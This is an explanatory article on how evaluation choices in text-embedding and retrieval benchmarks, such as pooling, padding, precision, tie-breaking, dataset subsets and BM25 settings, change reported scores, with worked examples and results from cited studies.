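First-token pooling is often called CLS pooling, after the special token that BERT puts at the start of every text.

Suppose a three-token text has the token vectors (4, 0), (1, 2) and (1, 4), and the query's embedding is (1, 1).

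| Rule | Embedding of the text | Cosine similarity to the query |
|---|---|---|
| First token | (4, 0) | 0.71 |
| Mean | (2, 2) | 1.00 |
| Last token | (1, 4) | 0.86 |

A competing document with a similarity of 0.9 would rank below this text under mean pooling and above it under the other two rules.

Which pooling rules can work depends on the network's attention, the mechanism that passes information between tokens. BERT's attention is bidirectional, so every token's vector can draw on the whole text. Most large language models have causal attention, in which a token's vector draws only on that token and the ones before it, so the first token's vector contains nothing about the rest of the text. In *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (2025), classification using a special first token added to a Llama model scored 0.301 on a scale from 0 to 1, barely above chance, while last-token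 pooling scored 0.853.

### How padding and end tokens go wrong

Models process texts in batches, and the software pads the shorter texts with meaningless tokens until all have the same length. A list called the attention mask marks which tokens are real. According to *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects* (2025), leaving out this mask in the widely used Transformers library makes the model treat padding as real input.

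The pooling code also has to skip the padding. If the example text ends with one padding token whose vector is (−2, 2), averaging all four vectors gives (1, 2) instead of (2, 2), and the similarity to the query falls from 1.00 to 0.95. Code that takes the vector in the last position gets the padding token's vector, whose similarity to the query is 0. With padding on the left, the last position is correct, but the first position holds padding.

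The longest text in a batch needs no padding, so a developer who checks the code on a single text will see the right vector. In a full run, however, a text's vector depends on the other texts in its batch, and the score can change with the batch size.

Padding can work on either side. Suganthan, Moiseev and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Decoder-Based Language Models for Diverse Encoder Downstream Tasks*, fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 models with left and right padding, and the average scores on a set of language-understanding tasks differed by at most half a point. Problems can arise when padding on one side is combined with pooling code written for the other.

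Many embedding models based on language models, such as E5-mistral, add a special end token to each text and use its vector as the text's embedding. If the tokenizer doesn't add the token, or truncation cuts it off, last-token pooling returns the vector of the final word or punctuation mark instead. Some software reuses the end token as padding, which *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects* lists as a common pitfall. Code that skips padding may then also skip the real end token.

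### Which rule is best to train with?

When someone designs a model, the choice of pooling rule usually makes little difference to the score, provided the model is trained with the rule it will use. But someone evaluating a finished model can get a much lower score by using a pooling rule the model wasn't trained with.

Leaderboard scores don't show which design choice improved a model when the models differ in several ways. When Tang and Yang (2024) wrote *Pooling And Attention*, the top models on MTEB differed in pooling, attention and training data. NV-Embed-v1 used bidirectional attention and a small trainable network for pooling, and scored 69.32. E5-mistral used causal attention and end-token pooling, and scored 66.63. Both started from the language model Mistral-7B, but their training data differed, so the 2.7-point gap can't be credited to NV-Embed's design alone.

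Tang and Yang trained five versions of Mistral-7B on the same 1.4 million examples. Compared with the simple design of E5-mistral, a design like NV-Embed's gained 2.1 points on retrieval and 1.0 on sentence similarity, but lost 4.8 on classification and 4.9 on clustering. Across the 48 datasets in these four categories, it lost an average of about 1.5 points. NV-Embed's lead on the leaderboard therefore probably came from something else, such as its training data. The experiment may slightly underrate trainable pooling, because all five versions used the same learning rate and at most 1,000 training steps, and a new layer that starts from random values may need more training.

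The authors' own design, which pools information from all the network's layers, gained 2.3 points on retrieval with bidirectional attention and lost 2.5 on clustering. With a much smaller base model, the retrieval gain shrank to 0.03 points. They left out mean pooling because earlier work had found it weaker, but other studies have trained otherwise identical models with it:

- *Sentence-BERT* (2019) trained BERT models for sentence similarity with two different objectives, using ten random seeds each.
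- *Negative Matters* (2025) trained bidirectional models on public retrieval data and tested them on MTEB.
- Suganthan and colleagues compared pooling rules under both kinds of attention.

The scores below are on different tests, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Study and model | First token | Mean | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sentence-BERT*, classification objective | 79.8 | 80.8 | – |
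| *Sentence-BERT*, regression objective | 86.6 | 87.4 | – |
| *Negative Matters* | – | 65.4 | 65.0 |
| Suganthan and colleagues, 2B, bidirectional | 88.7 | 89.4 | 89.1 |
| Suganthan and colleagues, 9B, bidirectional | 90.4 | 89.7 | 90.9 |
| Suganthan and colleagues, 2B, causal | – | 84.5 | 88.6 |
| Suganthan and colleagues, 9B, causal | – | 87.5 | 90.4 |

With bidirectional attention, the pooling rules score within about a point of each other, and their ranking changes with model size. Vera, Dua and colleagues (2025), in *EmbeddingGemma*, got a similar result when they trained a small Google embedding model with four kinds of pooling. Mean pooling had the best average on the multilingual MTEB, 53.6 against 52.6 to 53.1, but one of the alternatives scored higher on retrieval, 61.7 against 60.2.

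With causal attention, last-token pooling beats mean pooling by three to four points. About 70% of the smaller model's gap comes from one task, RTE, in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. RTE has only 277 test examples, and last-token pooling scored 86.6 on it while mean pooling scored 61.0. The gap averages 1.4 points over the other eight scores. In *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification*, mean pooling was slightly ahead on one dataset and slightly behind on the other, so mean pooling can work about as well with causal attention when the model is trained that way.

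These differences limit how much improvement can be credited to a new pooling method. *Negative Matters* proposes one that scores 65.87, nearly half a point above mean pooling. But NV-Embed's existing method scored 65.80 in the same experiment, so the new method improves on it by only 0.07 points.

### Running a finished model with the wrong rule

Few researchers measure the effect of choosing the wrong pooling rule, but there is some evidence from a commercial search system. *Scaling Multilingual Semantic Search in Uber Eats Delivery* (2026) compares three ways of getting an embedding from its model. The end token's vector put a correct result first for 18.1% of queries, compared with 3.0% for the last word's vector and 2.1% for the average. The paper explains this by saying that the end token works as a learned summary of the text, while the last word is often punctuation or the final field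 of a data record. The retrained models above differ by a few points at most, so a sixfold gap looks more like a mismatch between the model and the pooling rule than a difference in quality between the rules. An evaluator who accidentally dropped the end token could therefore get very low scores from a good model.

The end token has no such advantage when the model hasn't been trained to use it that way. *Resource-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models for Text Embeddings* (2025) tested language models with no embedding training on English clustering. Adding an end token gave consistently worse results than using the text's own last token. *ReverseEOL* (2026) also uses models without further training, but prompts them to state the text's meaning in one word. Last-token pooling then beat both mean and weighted-mean pooling, probably because the prompt makes the model condense the meaning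 at the last token.

The first token's usefulness depends on training in the same way. RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, makes little use of its first token in pretraining. In *General Purpose Text Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models for Scalable Inference* (2020), classifiers that used the frozen network's first token reached 75.5% accuracy, compared with 77.7% for the mean of its tokens. Fine-tuning the whole network raised accuracy to 90.5%. A large gain over a first-token baseline that hasn't been fine-tuned is therefore measured from an unusually low score.

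### Why does averaging work at all?

Averaging token vectors seems a crude way to summarize a text, because very different sets of vectors can have the same mean. For example, a text with the token vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) gets the embedding (1, 0), and so does a text with the token vector (1, 0) twice.

Hara, Kurita and colleagues (2026), in *Why Mean Pooling Works*, measured how often this happens in real models. For a pair of texts, they calculate

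$$\text{SOCM} = (1 - d_\mu)\, d_\Sigma$$

Here $d_\mu$ is the distance between the two normalized means and $d_\Sigma$ is the distance between the spreads of the token vectors around them, both scaled from 0 to 1. The value is high when the means are close but the spreads differ, so that averaging hides a difference between the texts. In the example, $d_\mu$ is 0 and $d_\Sigma$ is 0.25, so the value is 0.25.

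They averaged this measure over 499,500 pairs of Wikipedia texts. BERT without embedding training scored 0.396, while E5-base and GTE-base, two embedding models built on it, scored 0.029 and 0.018. In GTE-base, the token vectors within a text lie close together, so averaging them loses little information. This is likely because the training objective depends only on the average, which pushes every token vector to represent the meaning of the whole text. However, all-MiniLM-L12-v2 scored 0.313, higher than the 0.242 of the network it was built from.

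Across 12 models, a lower value was associated with a higher MTEB score (rank correlation −0.68). Four of the 12 had no embedding training, so part of this correlation may reflect the difference between trained and untrained models. The study explains why averaging does little harm in many models trained with it, but it didn't compare mean pooling with other rules, so it doesn't show that averaging is the best choice. It also suggests that the harm from a wrong pooling rule varies between models. If a text's token vectors nearly coincide, as in GTE-base, picking one of them should give almost the same embedding as averaging them all.

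### When vector length changes the ranking

Once each text has a single vector, the evaluator has to compare them. The dot product favours longer vectors and cosine similarity ignores length, so the two can rank documents differently unless the evaluator normalizes the vectors first. Normalizing only the query wouldn't help, because its length multiplies every document's dot product by the same factor. The documents' lengths have to be equal. Once all vectors have length 1, ranking by straight-line distance gives the same order too, since

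$$\|q - d\|^2 = 2 - 2\cos\theta$$

Normalization can also hide a pooling error. Suppose the padding vector in the earlier example were (0, 0). Averaging it in would give (1.5, 1.5) instead of (2, 2), which leaves the cosine similarity unchanged but lowers the dot product by a quarter. Short documents usually get the most padding, so their dot products would fall the most.

Readers can check such details only if a paper reports them. *Agent Retrieval Bench* (Qin and Xie, 2026), a benchmark for finding the files that a coding program needs, reports that every vector is normalized, so dot products equal cosine similarities. It also lists each model's pooling rule and length limit, and marks one model's scores as provisional because of a tokenizer problem. The top three embedding models have mean reciprocal ranks of 0.238, 0.234 and 0.227, so a small difference in setup could change their order.

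### Fewer digits, more ties

The standard number format, FP32, has 23 bits for the digits of a number. FP16 and BF16, which save memory and time, have 10 and 7. Between 0.5 and 1, neighbouring BF16 numbers are 1/256 apart, or about 0.004. If two documents have similarities of 0.8302 and 0.8311, both values therefore round to 0.8320 and the documents tie.

Lower precision also changes the embeddings slightly. *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a study of systems that find documents for a language model, measured the distance between embeddings of the same text in different numerical formats. For a BGE model, the distance from FP32 was 0.0006 with FP16 and 0.0063 with BF16. With vectors of length 1, a shift of 0.0063 in a document's embedding can change its similarity to a query by at most 0.0063, so it can change the order of two documents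 only if their similarity scores are already very close.

These differences are systematic rather than random. At any given precision, each of the three models tested gave identical embeddings in five repeated runs. A team can therefore reproduce its own BF16 score exactly and still get a different score from a team that uses FP32.

Ties can have a larger effect. Yang, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Evaluation Protocol for Low-Precision Retrieval*, ran embedding models and rerankers in both formats. Where documents tied, they calculated the average score over all possible orders and the score for the order the evaluation software used. They also tried keeping the model in BF16 and computing only the final similarity in FP32.

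The table shows the results for the two embedding models. The first two tests reorder a short list of candidates for each query. The third averages scores across ten MTEB retrieval datasets, with 1,000 candidates per query. AskUbuntu uses mean average precision over the first three results, and the other two tests use nDCG@10.

| Test and model | FP32 | BF16, reported | BF16, average over tie orders | BF16, final step in FP32 |
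|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRACL, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 63.94 | 64.52 | 63.98 | 64.01 |
| MIRACL, multilingual-e5-large | 64.78 | 65.70 | 64.81 | 64.80 |
| AskUbuntu, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 29.54 | 30.10 | 29.65 | 29.69 |
| AskUbuntu, multilingual-e5-large | 29.13 | 31.31 | 29.47 | 29.70 |
| MTEB retrieval, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 45.59 | 45.55 | 45.50 | 45.50 |
| MTEB retrieval, multilingual-e5-large | 43.20 | 43.66 | 43.13 | 43.35 |

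On the first two tests, the less precise format appears to improve both models because of the order of the candidates. AskUbuntu's data lists all the correct answers before the wrong ones, and the software keeps that order when scores tie, so a correct answer always ranks above a wrong one with the same score. On AskUbuntu, Qwen3 leads by 0.4 points in FP32, while E5 leads by 1.2 in BF16. E5 gains more, probably because its similarities fall in a narrow range and tie more often. Doing the final step in FP32 removes almost all of the gap. On the larger retrieval test, the reported scores change by less than half a point.

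Rerankers can be much more sensitive to numerical precision, because many of their scores lie close to 1, where BF16 can round different scores to the same value. For one MIRACL query, Qwen3-Reranker-0.6B in BF16 gave at least 19 passages a score of exactly 0.99609375. Over the whole dataset, its nDCG@10 could vary by 25.6 points on average depending on the order of tied passages. It reportedly beat a competing reranker by 75.0 to 74.5 in BF16 but lost by 73.5 to 74.1 in FP32. Running only the final step in FP32 reduced the possible variation from ties to 1.1 points. This change usually takes one line of code and hardly any extra time, so it is worth making even when the rest of the model has to run in BF16.

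Developers can also store a model's weights with fewer bits. Vera and colleagues prepared EmbeddingGemma for this during training. On the English MTEB, it scored 69.67 with BF16 weights, 69.49 with 8-bit weights and 69.31 with 4-bit weights. On the code benchmark, the 4-bit version lost 0.8 points. A model not trained for this could lose more.

### Exact and approximate search

Exact search compares the query with every document, while approximate search compares it with only some. The most common method, HNSW, links each document's vector to some of its near neighbours. A search starts at one point in this network and keeps following links to vectors closer to the query, so it can miss a good document that no link on its path leads to.

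*Operational Advice for Dense and Sparse Retrievers* (Lin, 2024) compared the two on BEIR using the same BGE embeddings. HNSW builds its network partly at random, so Lin built it five times for each dataset.

| Dataset | Documents | Average loss with HNSW (points of nDCG@10) |
|---|---|---|
| Quora | 0.5 million | 0.0 |
| Natural Questions | 2.7 million | 0.2 |
| Signal-1M | 2.9 million | 1.0 |
| HotpotQA | 5.2 million | 1.0 |
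| Climate-FEVER | 5.4 million | 0.0 |
| BioASQ | 14.9 million | 1.5 |

Losses tend to grow with collection size, but Climate-FEVER shows that size isn't the only factor. Averaging can hide these losses. For another model, *Anserini Gets Dense Retrieval* (2023) reports a BEIR average of 0.417 with exact search and 0.415 with HNSW. Results can also vary between builds. On the news dataset TREC-NEWS, the five builds ranged from 0.7 points below exact search to 0.4 above it.

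Fixing the random seed removes this variation. Wang and colleagues got identical results in five runs with every approximate index they tested. But an index can miss the same document in every run, so identical results don't show that approximate search agrees with exact search.

The errors don't affect all models equally. *The Impacts of Data, Ordering, and Intrinsic Dimensionality on Recall* (2024) changed the order in which it added documents to an HNSW index and ranked 16 embedding models by nDCG. The model bge-micro fell from 12th to 15th, and the second- and third-place models swapped under one of the orders. The search kept only 10 candidates at a time, compared with Lin's 1,000, so a normal setup should produce fewer such changes.

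For comparing models, exact search avoids the problem and is often fast enough. On Lin's desktop computer, exact search handled 2.6 queries per second on BioASQ, the largest BEIR collection, compared with 56 for HNSW. BioASQ has only 500 queries, so the test takes a little over three minutes once the embeddings are ready. HotpotQA, with 7,405 queries, takes about a quarter of an hour.

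## Can the same embeddings get different scores?

Two teams can compute identical vectors for every text in a benchmark and still publish different scores, because benchmarks often don't fully specify how to turn the vectors into a score.

### Combining the parts of a similarity test

A sentence-similarity score is a correlation between a model's cosine similarities and people's ratings of the same sentence pairs. Pearson's correlation measures how close the relationship is to a straight line. Spearman's correlation replaces both lists with ranks first, so only the order matters. If there are no ties,

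$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of pairs and $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of pair $i$. If five pairs have ratings of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and similarities of 0.80, 0.81, 0.83, 0.87 and 0.95, Spearman's correlation is a perfect 1 and Pearson's is 0.93.

Some evaluators also train a small linear model, called a regressor, to predict ratings from the embeddings. SentEval, a widely used toolkit for testing sentence embeddings, does this by default on two of the seven usual tests. A regressor can use information that cosine similarity misses, so its scores measure a different property of the embeddings.

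The least visible choice is how to combine subsets. Each yearly test from STS12 to STS16 contains several subsets on different topics. An evaluator can compute one correlation over all the pairs ("all"), or compute one per subset and take either the plain average ("mean") or an average weighted by subset size ("wmean"). An invented test with two subsets shows how much the results can differ.

| Subset | Human ratings | Cosine similarities |
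|---|---|---|
| Headlines | 1, 2, 3 | 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 |
| Forum posts | 3.5, 4, 5 | 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 |

The model ranks the pairs within each subset in the same order as people did, so "mean" and "wmean" both give 1. But it scores every headline pair as more similar than every forum pair, while people did the reverse, so "all" gives −0.54.

The appendix to *SimCSE* (2021), the paper that introduced the SimCSE model, lists the regressor, correlation and averaging method used in ten papers, including itself. The papers used six different combinations. Most did not state how they combined subsets, so SimCSE's developers had to infer some of the methods from code or by matching published numbers. The table shows their reproductions, averaged over the seven tests. BERT-whitening transforms BERT's embeddings so that their dimensions are uncorrelated and equally spread out. Its developers fitted the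 transformation either on sentences from separate datasets (NLI) or on the test's own sentences, without using the ratings.

| Model | "all" | "wmean" | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-BERT | 74.85 | 73.55 | 74.89 |
| BERT-whitening, fitted on NLI | 66.28 | 67.59 | 67.63 |
| BERT-whitening, fitted on test sentences | 64.26 | 69.19 | 69.21 |

Sentence-BERT's published score clearly comes from "all" and the whitening scores from "wmean". Which sentences seem better for fitting the whitening depends on this choice. Fitting on the test's own sentences scores 1.6 points higher than the alternative with "wmean" but 2.0 points lower with "all". On STS12 alone, the version fitted on test sentences scores 63.38 with "wmean" and 42.88 with "all".

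Mixing the two conventions can also create an apparent gain. Whitening Sentence-BERT's embeddings with the test sentences gives a published score of 76.56, which looks 1.7 points better than Sentence-BERT's 74.89. When SimCSE's developers scored the whitened version with "all", it got 72.64, which is 2.2 points worse than Sentence-BERT. A reader would have had trouble spotting this, because the paper on BERT-flow, a related method, said it used the same setting as Sentence-BERT, but its numbers match "wmean".

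SimCSE outperforms the better version of BERT-flow under both conventions, by 9.7 points with "all" and 6.9 with "wmean". Its developers published both results but prefer "all", which gives the larger lead, arguing that real applications mix topics.

### Classifiers and clusters

Classification tasks usually train a logistic regression classifier on the embeddings, which learns a weight for each dimension. Eger, Rücklé and Gurevych (2019) warned in *Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Sentence Embeddings* that this favours embeddings with more dimensions. The models they compared ranged from 300 to 4,096 dimensions. When they trained larger word2vec vectors and averaged them over each sentence, accuracy rose with the number of dimensions. Two models designed for sentences had little or no advantage over averages of the same size.

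Vector size is a confound if a paper claims a better way to train or combine vectors. It matters less to someone choosing between finished models, because they get the higher score along with the longer vector, and the drawback is mainly the extra storage.

A stronger classifier can also change the comparison. Eger and colleagues cite an earlier paper that replaced logistic regression with a small neural network. The paper's own embeddings gained 3.4 points and those of InferSent, a competing model, gained 2.2, so the gap moved by 1.2 points in favour of the paper's embeddings. Supporters of logistic regression argue that a simple classifier reveals more about the embeddings themselves. Eger and colleagues reply that people who use embeddings would probably choose a more powerful classifier, and recommend reporting results from both.

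Eger and colleagues also tested a rescaling step that takes a few lines of code. It subtracts the mean from each dimension, divides by the standard deviation, and then sets every vector's length to 1. On a sentence-similarity test scored with cosine similarity and Pearson's correlation, the score for averaged GloVe vectors rose from 0.41 to 0.62. Google's Universal Sentence Encoder, the best model before rescaling, stayed at 0.70, while Sent2Vec rose from 0.67 to 0.71. The gap between the best and worst of nine models shrank from 29 points to 9. With trained classifiers, the gains were often much smaller, but the order of some models still changed. They therefore suggest treating rescaling as a hyperparameter and tuning it for each model and task.

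Clustering adds chance because the k-means algorithm starts with randomly chosen centres. It assigns each text to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its texts, and repeats until nothing changes. Suppose four texts have embeddings at (0, 0), (0, 1), (3, 0) and (3, 1), with the first two on one subject and the last two on another. If k-means starts from (0, 0) and (3, 1), it finds the two subjects. If it starts from (0, 0) and (0, 1), it groups (0, 0) with (3, 0) and (0, 1) with (3, 1), then stops because every text is already closest to its own group's centre. A third of the possible starting pairs produce these clusters, which are unrelated to the subjects.

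MTEB fixes random seeds because, according to Chung and colleagues, the results of k-means and classifier training depend on the starting point. They don't report how much scores varied before MTEB fixed the seeds. A fixed seed makes each score repeatable, but the score still comes from only one seed, which may favor one model over another. MTEB also gives a task a new version when its protocol changes, for example in how it samples texts, so two scores on the same task are comparable only if the versions match.

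### Who wins a tie?

A search program sorts documents by score, so it needs a rule for breaking ties. Low numerical precision creates many ties, but they also occur without it. For example, two documents with identical text get the same embedding. MTEB orders such documents by their position in the collection, according to the dataset page *BEIR — unified schema*.

Suppose that $a$ documents score higher than the only relevant one, which shares its score with others in a group of $t$. If every order within the group is equally likely, the expected score is

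$$E[\text{nDCG@10}] = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{r=a+1}^{\min(a+t,\,10)} \frac{1}{\log_2(r+1)}$$

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tie Handling Is Part of the Evaluation Protocol*, applied this formula to recommender systems. A common test mixes one product that a user chose with, say, 30 random ones. If a method gives all 31 the same score, its expected nDCG@10 is 0.147. But if the data file lists the chosen product first and the software keeps the file's order for ties, the same method gets a perfect 1.

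They then tried this on 30,000 test cases from Amazon's beauty category. One method scored products by three yes-or-no attributes, such as whether they were fragrance-free. These allow only eight combinations, so some of the 31 products always tie. This method's nDCG@10 was 0.847 when ties were left in file order and 0.170 when a fixed pseudo-random rule broke them. A second method with few ties scored 0.169 either way, so the first method's lead was 0.68 or 0.002, depending on the rule. On film data, a similar attribute method beat a simple popularity ranking by 0.838 to 0.591 in file order, but lost by 0.233 to 0.591 under the pseudo-random rule. Guo and colleagues chose methods that tie often and don't estimate how common the problem is.

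The handling of ties affected published research on knowledge graphs, which store facts as triples such as (Vivaldi, born in, Venice). A model learns embeddings for the people, places and relations. The test hides one part of a true triple, and the model ranks every candidate for the gap. Sun, Vashishth and colleagues (2019), in *A Re-evaluation of Knowledge Graph Completion Methods*, investigated several neural methods with suspiciously large gains. The table shows the methods' mean reciprocal ranks on one standard dataset when the correct answer is placed first, at random or last among the tied candidates.

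| Method | Published | Correct answer first | Random | Correct answer last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvE | 0.325 | 0.324 | 0.324 | 0.324 |
| RotatE | 0.338 | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.336 |
| ConvKB | 0.396 | 0.407 | 0.243 | 0.130 |
| CapsE | 0.523 | 0.511 | 0.150 | 0.134 |

CapsE seemed 61% better than ConvE because its evaluation code ranked the correct answer first whenever it tied with wrong ones. With ties in random order, CapsE scored less than half as much as ConvE. The original rule would give a perfect score to a model that always outputs the same number. On average, 197 wrong answers tied with the correct one in CapsE, compared with about 0.002 in ConvE. The ties arose from a common network operation that replaces negative values with zero. In CapsE, it zeroed about 92% of the values for a typical correct triple, which left many triples indistinguishable.

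One warning sign had been that ConvKB was 22% better than ConvE on this dataset but 42% worse on another. Ties don't explain every inflated score. A fifth method, KBAT, fell from 0.518 to 0.157 under all three rules because its original code had leaked test data. Sun and colleagues recommend ordering tied answers randomly, since putting the correct answer last lowers a model's score for ties that random order would sometimes break in its favor.

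In ordinary keyword search, ties matter much less. In *The Impact of Score Ties on Repeatability in Document Ranking*, Lin and Yang (2018) indexed several collections five times each with the Lucene search engine. Lucene breaks ties by an internal number that depends on the order in which parallel processes add documents, so tied documents could be ranked differently in each index. Scores usually changed only in the fourth decimal place. The largest difference was 0.27 points on news and web pages and 0.58 on tweets, which tie more often because many have the same length. Lin and Yang point out that even small differences can be nearly as large as successive improvements on some leaderboards.

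Embedding similarities rarely tie at full precision, so the rule for ordering ties matters mainly when evaluators use low precision. Qwen3-Reranker-0.6B narrowly beat its competitor in BF16, but trailed it by 5.8 points when Yang and colleagues averaged the same results over all possible tie orders.

### Removing the input from the results

ArguAna, one of the BEIR datasets, tests how well a model finds the best counterargument to an argument. Thakur and colleagues built the collection from pairs of arguments and counterarguments, and the queries are arguments too, so a query can retrieve itself. Because a text is most similar to itself, the query normally ranks first and the right counterargument can rank second at best. In that case, even a perfect model scores only 0.631.

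*A Systematic Multi-Domain Evaluation of Document Retrievers* (2026) describes removing the query from the results as common practice. If one team does this and another doesn't, their scores aren't comparable. Leaving the query in also shrinks real differences between models. Suppose two models both rank the query first, but one ranks the counterargument second and the other ranks it third. The first model leads by 0.131 with the query in the results and by 0.369 with it removed.

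The removal rule can vary. The simplest version drops the document that shares the query's identifier. *WhatWorkedBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that includes ArguAna data, drops every document whose text matches the query's after normalization, which also removes a second copy under another identifier.

Word analogies have a similar rule, and it has influenced what people believe about embeddings well beyond benchmark scores. To complete "man is to king as woman is to …", the software looks for the word $d$ with the highest value of

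$$\cos(d, \text{king}) - \cos(d, \text{man}) + \cos(d, \text{woman})$$

The standard code for analogy tests never returns any of the three input words. In *Fair is Better than Sensational*, Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019) removed this restriction and repeated Google's analogy test with a well-known set of word2vec vectors. Accuracy fell from 0.74 to 0.21, mostly because the code now returned input words, as in "man is to king as woman is to king". A second formula, which multiplies the similarities instead of adding them, fell only from 0.75 to 0.47, so removing the restriction widened the gap between the two formulas from 1 point to 26.

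The restriction is reasonable for Google's test, where all four words in a question are different. It is a problem when an input word could be the right answer. Researchers have often cited "man is to doctor as woman is to nurse" as evidence of gender bias in embeddings, and *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016) took its title from another example. But the restriction prevented the software from answering "doctor" or "computer programmer". When Nissim and colleagues removed it, the additive formula gave those answers.

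These unrestricted answers aren't good evidence that the vectors are unbiased either, because the additive formula often returns the second word whatever the question. Nissim and colleagues stress that embeddings contain human biases and that other methods measure them better. They also found that a vocabulary limit could change the result. The 2016 paper considered only the 50,000 most frequent words. Its search method completed "man is to doctor as woman is to …" with "midwife", but with the limits removed the answer was "gynecologist", word number 51,839.

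### When the right document has an unmarked copy

If a collection contains two copies of a relevant document and the relevance judgements list only one, a model gets no credit for finding the other. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues found many duplicates in BRIGHT, the benchmark of difficult search tasks. In the Stack Overflow task, only 62% of the documents are unique once spaces at either end are trimmed. Most duplicates are fragments that aren't relevant to any query, but some are copies of relevant documents.

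To measure the effect, they marked every copy of a relevant document as relevant and recalculated nDCG@10 from the same rankings. The table gives the results for the Stack Overflow task and the average change over the seven tasks based on Stack Exchange forums. The BGE and SPLADE-v3 results include a BM25 component.

| System | Stack Overflow, original | Stack Overflow, corrected | Average change, seven tasks |
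|---|---|---|---|
| SPLADE-v3 | 18.6 | 19.1 | +0.1 |
| BGE | 20.5 | 21.0 | +0.1 |
| Diver-Retriever-4B | 20.7 | 21.4 | +0.2 |
| Reason-Embed-4B | 36.2 | 37.6 | +0.4 |

The strongest system gained most, because missing judgements lower a system's score only when it finds the relevant documents that were left unjudged. The original judgements therefore slightly understated its lead. The ranking did not change here, but a correction of 1.4 points on one task would be enough to reorder systems with close scores.

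A correction can also lower a score. On the sustainable living task, BGE and Reason-Embed-4B each lost 0.1 points. nDCG divides a system's score by the best possible score. Marking more documents as relevant raises that best possible score, so a system that doesn't rank the extra copies highly gets a lower nDCG.

Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues recommend removing the duplicates from BRIGHT. In the meantime, they have added the corrected judgements to Pyserini. Researchers now have two sets of judgements for the same benchmark and need to say which one they used.

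### Which BEIR datasets count?

Two papers can agree on every individual score and still report different averages if they average over different datasets. In the 2023 version of their paper, Kamalloo and colleagues call the use of "partially overlapping subsets" of BEIR's 18 datasets the most concerning problem in how researchers report results. The studies of titles and capital letters described earlier each used 13 datasets, and the original MTEB has 15 for retrieval.

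Kamalloo and colleagues published scores for each of 18 datasets. Over all 18, BM25 leads the dense model TAS-B by half a point, but leaving out one dataset can reverse that lead or more than double it.

| Datasets in the average | BM25 | TAS-B |
|---|---|---|
| All 18 | 0.429 | 0.424 |
| Without Touché-2020 | 0.433 | 0.436 |
| Without TREC-COVID | 0.416 | 0.419 |
| Without Natural Questions | 0.435 | 0.422 |

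An evaluation on only 11 datasets could put BM25 ahead by up to 4.5 points or TAS-B ahead by up to 3.7, depending on which datasets are chosen. Nobody is likely to choose such an extreme subset on purpose, but a selection made for convenience can still favour one kind of model.

The reversal without Touché-2020 also depends on splitting the documents. If they were truncated instead, TAS-B would average about 0.429 on the remaining 17 datasets and still trail BM25.

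There can be good reasons for leaving a dataset out. BioASQ, the largest collection, takes a lot of compute to embed. Touché-2020 has few queries, and about 20% of its documents are very short, unlike in other BEIR datasets, according to *Systematic Evaluation of Neural Retrieval Models on the Touché 2020 Argument Retrieval* (2024). But BM25 scores 0.367 on it and TAS-B only 0.222, so anyone who drops it after seeing the results is also choosing to favor TAS-B. Kamalloo and colleagues ask researchers to report all 18 scores. Readers can then recalculate the average over the datasets two papers share.

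## Can the choice of BM25 baseline create a gain?

Papers on dense retrieval usually report a new model's lead over BM25, a word-matching formula that needs no training. That lead depends on how good the authors' BM25 is. Lin, Crane and colleagues (2016), in *Toward Reproducible Baselines*, complain that authors often write little more than "we used BM25". That leaves out the version of the formula, its settings, and how the software turned the text into words.

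### How BM25 scores a document

For a query $Q$ and a document $D$, BM25 adds up one product for each word $t$ in the query:

$$\sum_{t \in Q} \underbrace{\log\frac{N-n_t+0.5}{n_t+0.5}}_{\text{rarity}} \cdot \underbrace{\frac{(k_1+1)\,tf_{t,D}}{tf_{t,D}+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|D|}{L}\right)}}_{\text{repeats in the document}} \cdot \underbrace{\frac{(k_3+1)\,tf_{t,Q}}{k_3+tf_{t,Q}}}_{\text{repeats in the query}}$$

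Here $N$ is the number of documents in the collection, $n_t$ is the number that contain the word, $tf$ is the number of times the word occurs in the document or the query, $|D|$ is the document's length, and $L$ is the average document length.

The rarity part, called inverse document frequency (IDF), gives more weight to words that appear in fewer documents. In a collection of a million documents, a word found in 100 of them gets a weight of 9.2, and a word found in 100,000 gets 2.2.

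The setting $k_1$ controls how quickly repeats of a term add less to its score. With $k_1 = 0.9$ and a document of average length, one occurrence counts as 1.00, two as 1.31 and ten as 1.74. The total stays below 1.9 however often the term occurs.

Long documents contain more words and so match more queries by accident. The setting $b$ controls how strongly BM25 corrects for this, from 0 (no correction) to 1 (full correction). Suppose document A has average length and contains a query word once, while document B is three times as long and contains it twice. With $k_1 = 0.9$ and $b = 0.4$, the defaults in Pyserini, B scores higher than A (1.05 against 1.00). With $k_1 = 1.2$ and $b = 0.75$, another common choice, A scores higher than B (1.00 against 0.88).

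Finally, $k_3$ controls how much repeating a word in the query increases its weight. At 0, repeats make no difference. As $k_3$ grows towards infinity, the weight of a word that occurs three times approaches three times that of a single occurrence. Lucene, which underlies much search software, weights words in proportion to their number of occurrences in the query. The choice hardly ever matters for a three-word query.

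### Five search engines that all ran BM25

Mühleisen, Samar and colleagues (2014) stored documents in ordinary databases and wrote BM25 as a database query. They concluded in *Old dogs are great at new tricks* that the results were on par with those of purpose-built search engines. However, Lin, Crane and colleagues cite the same paper for "large differences in effectiveness" among four systems that were all described as running BM25. Both descriptions can be right if the purpose-built engines also differed from each other.

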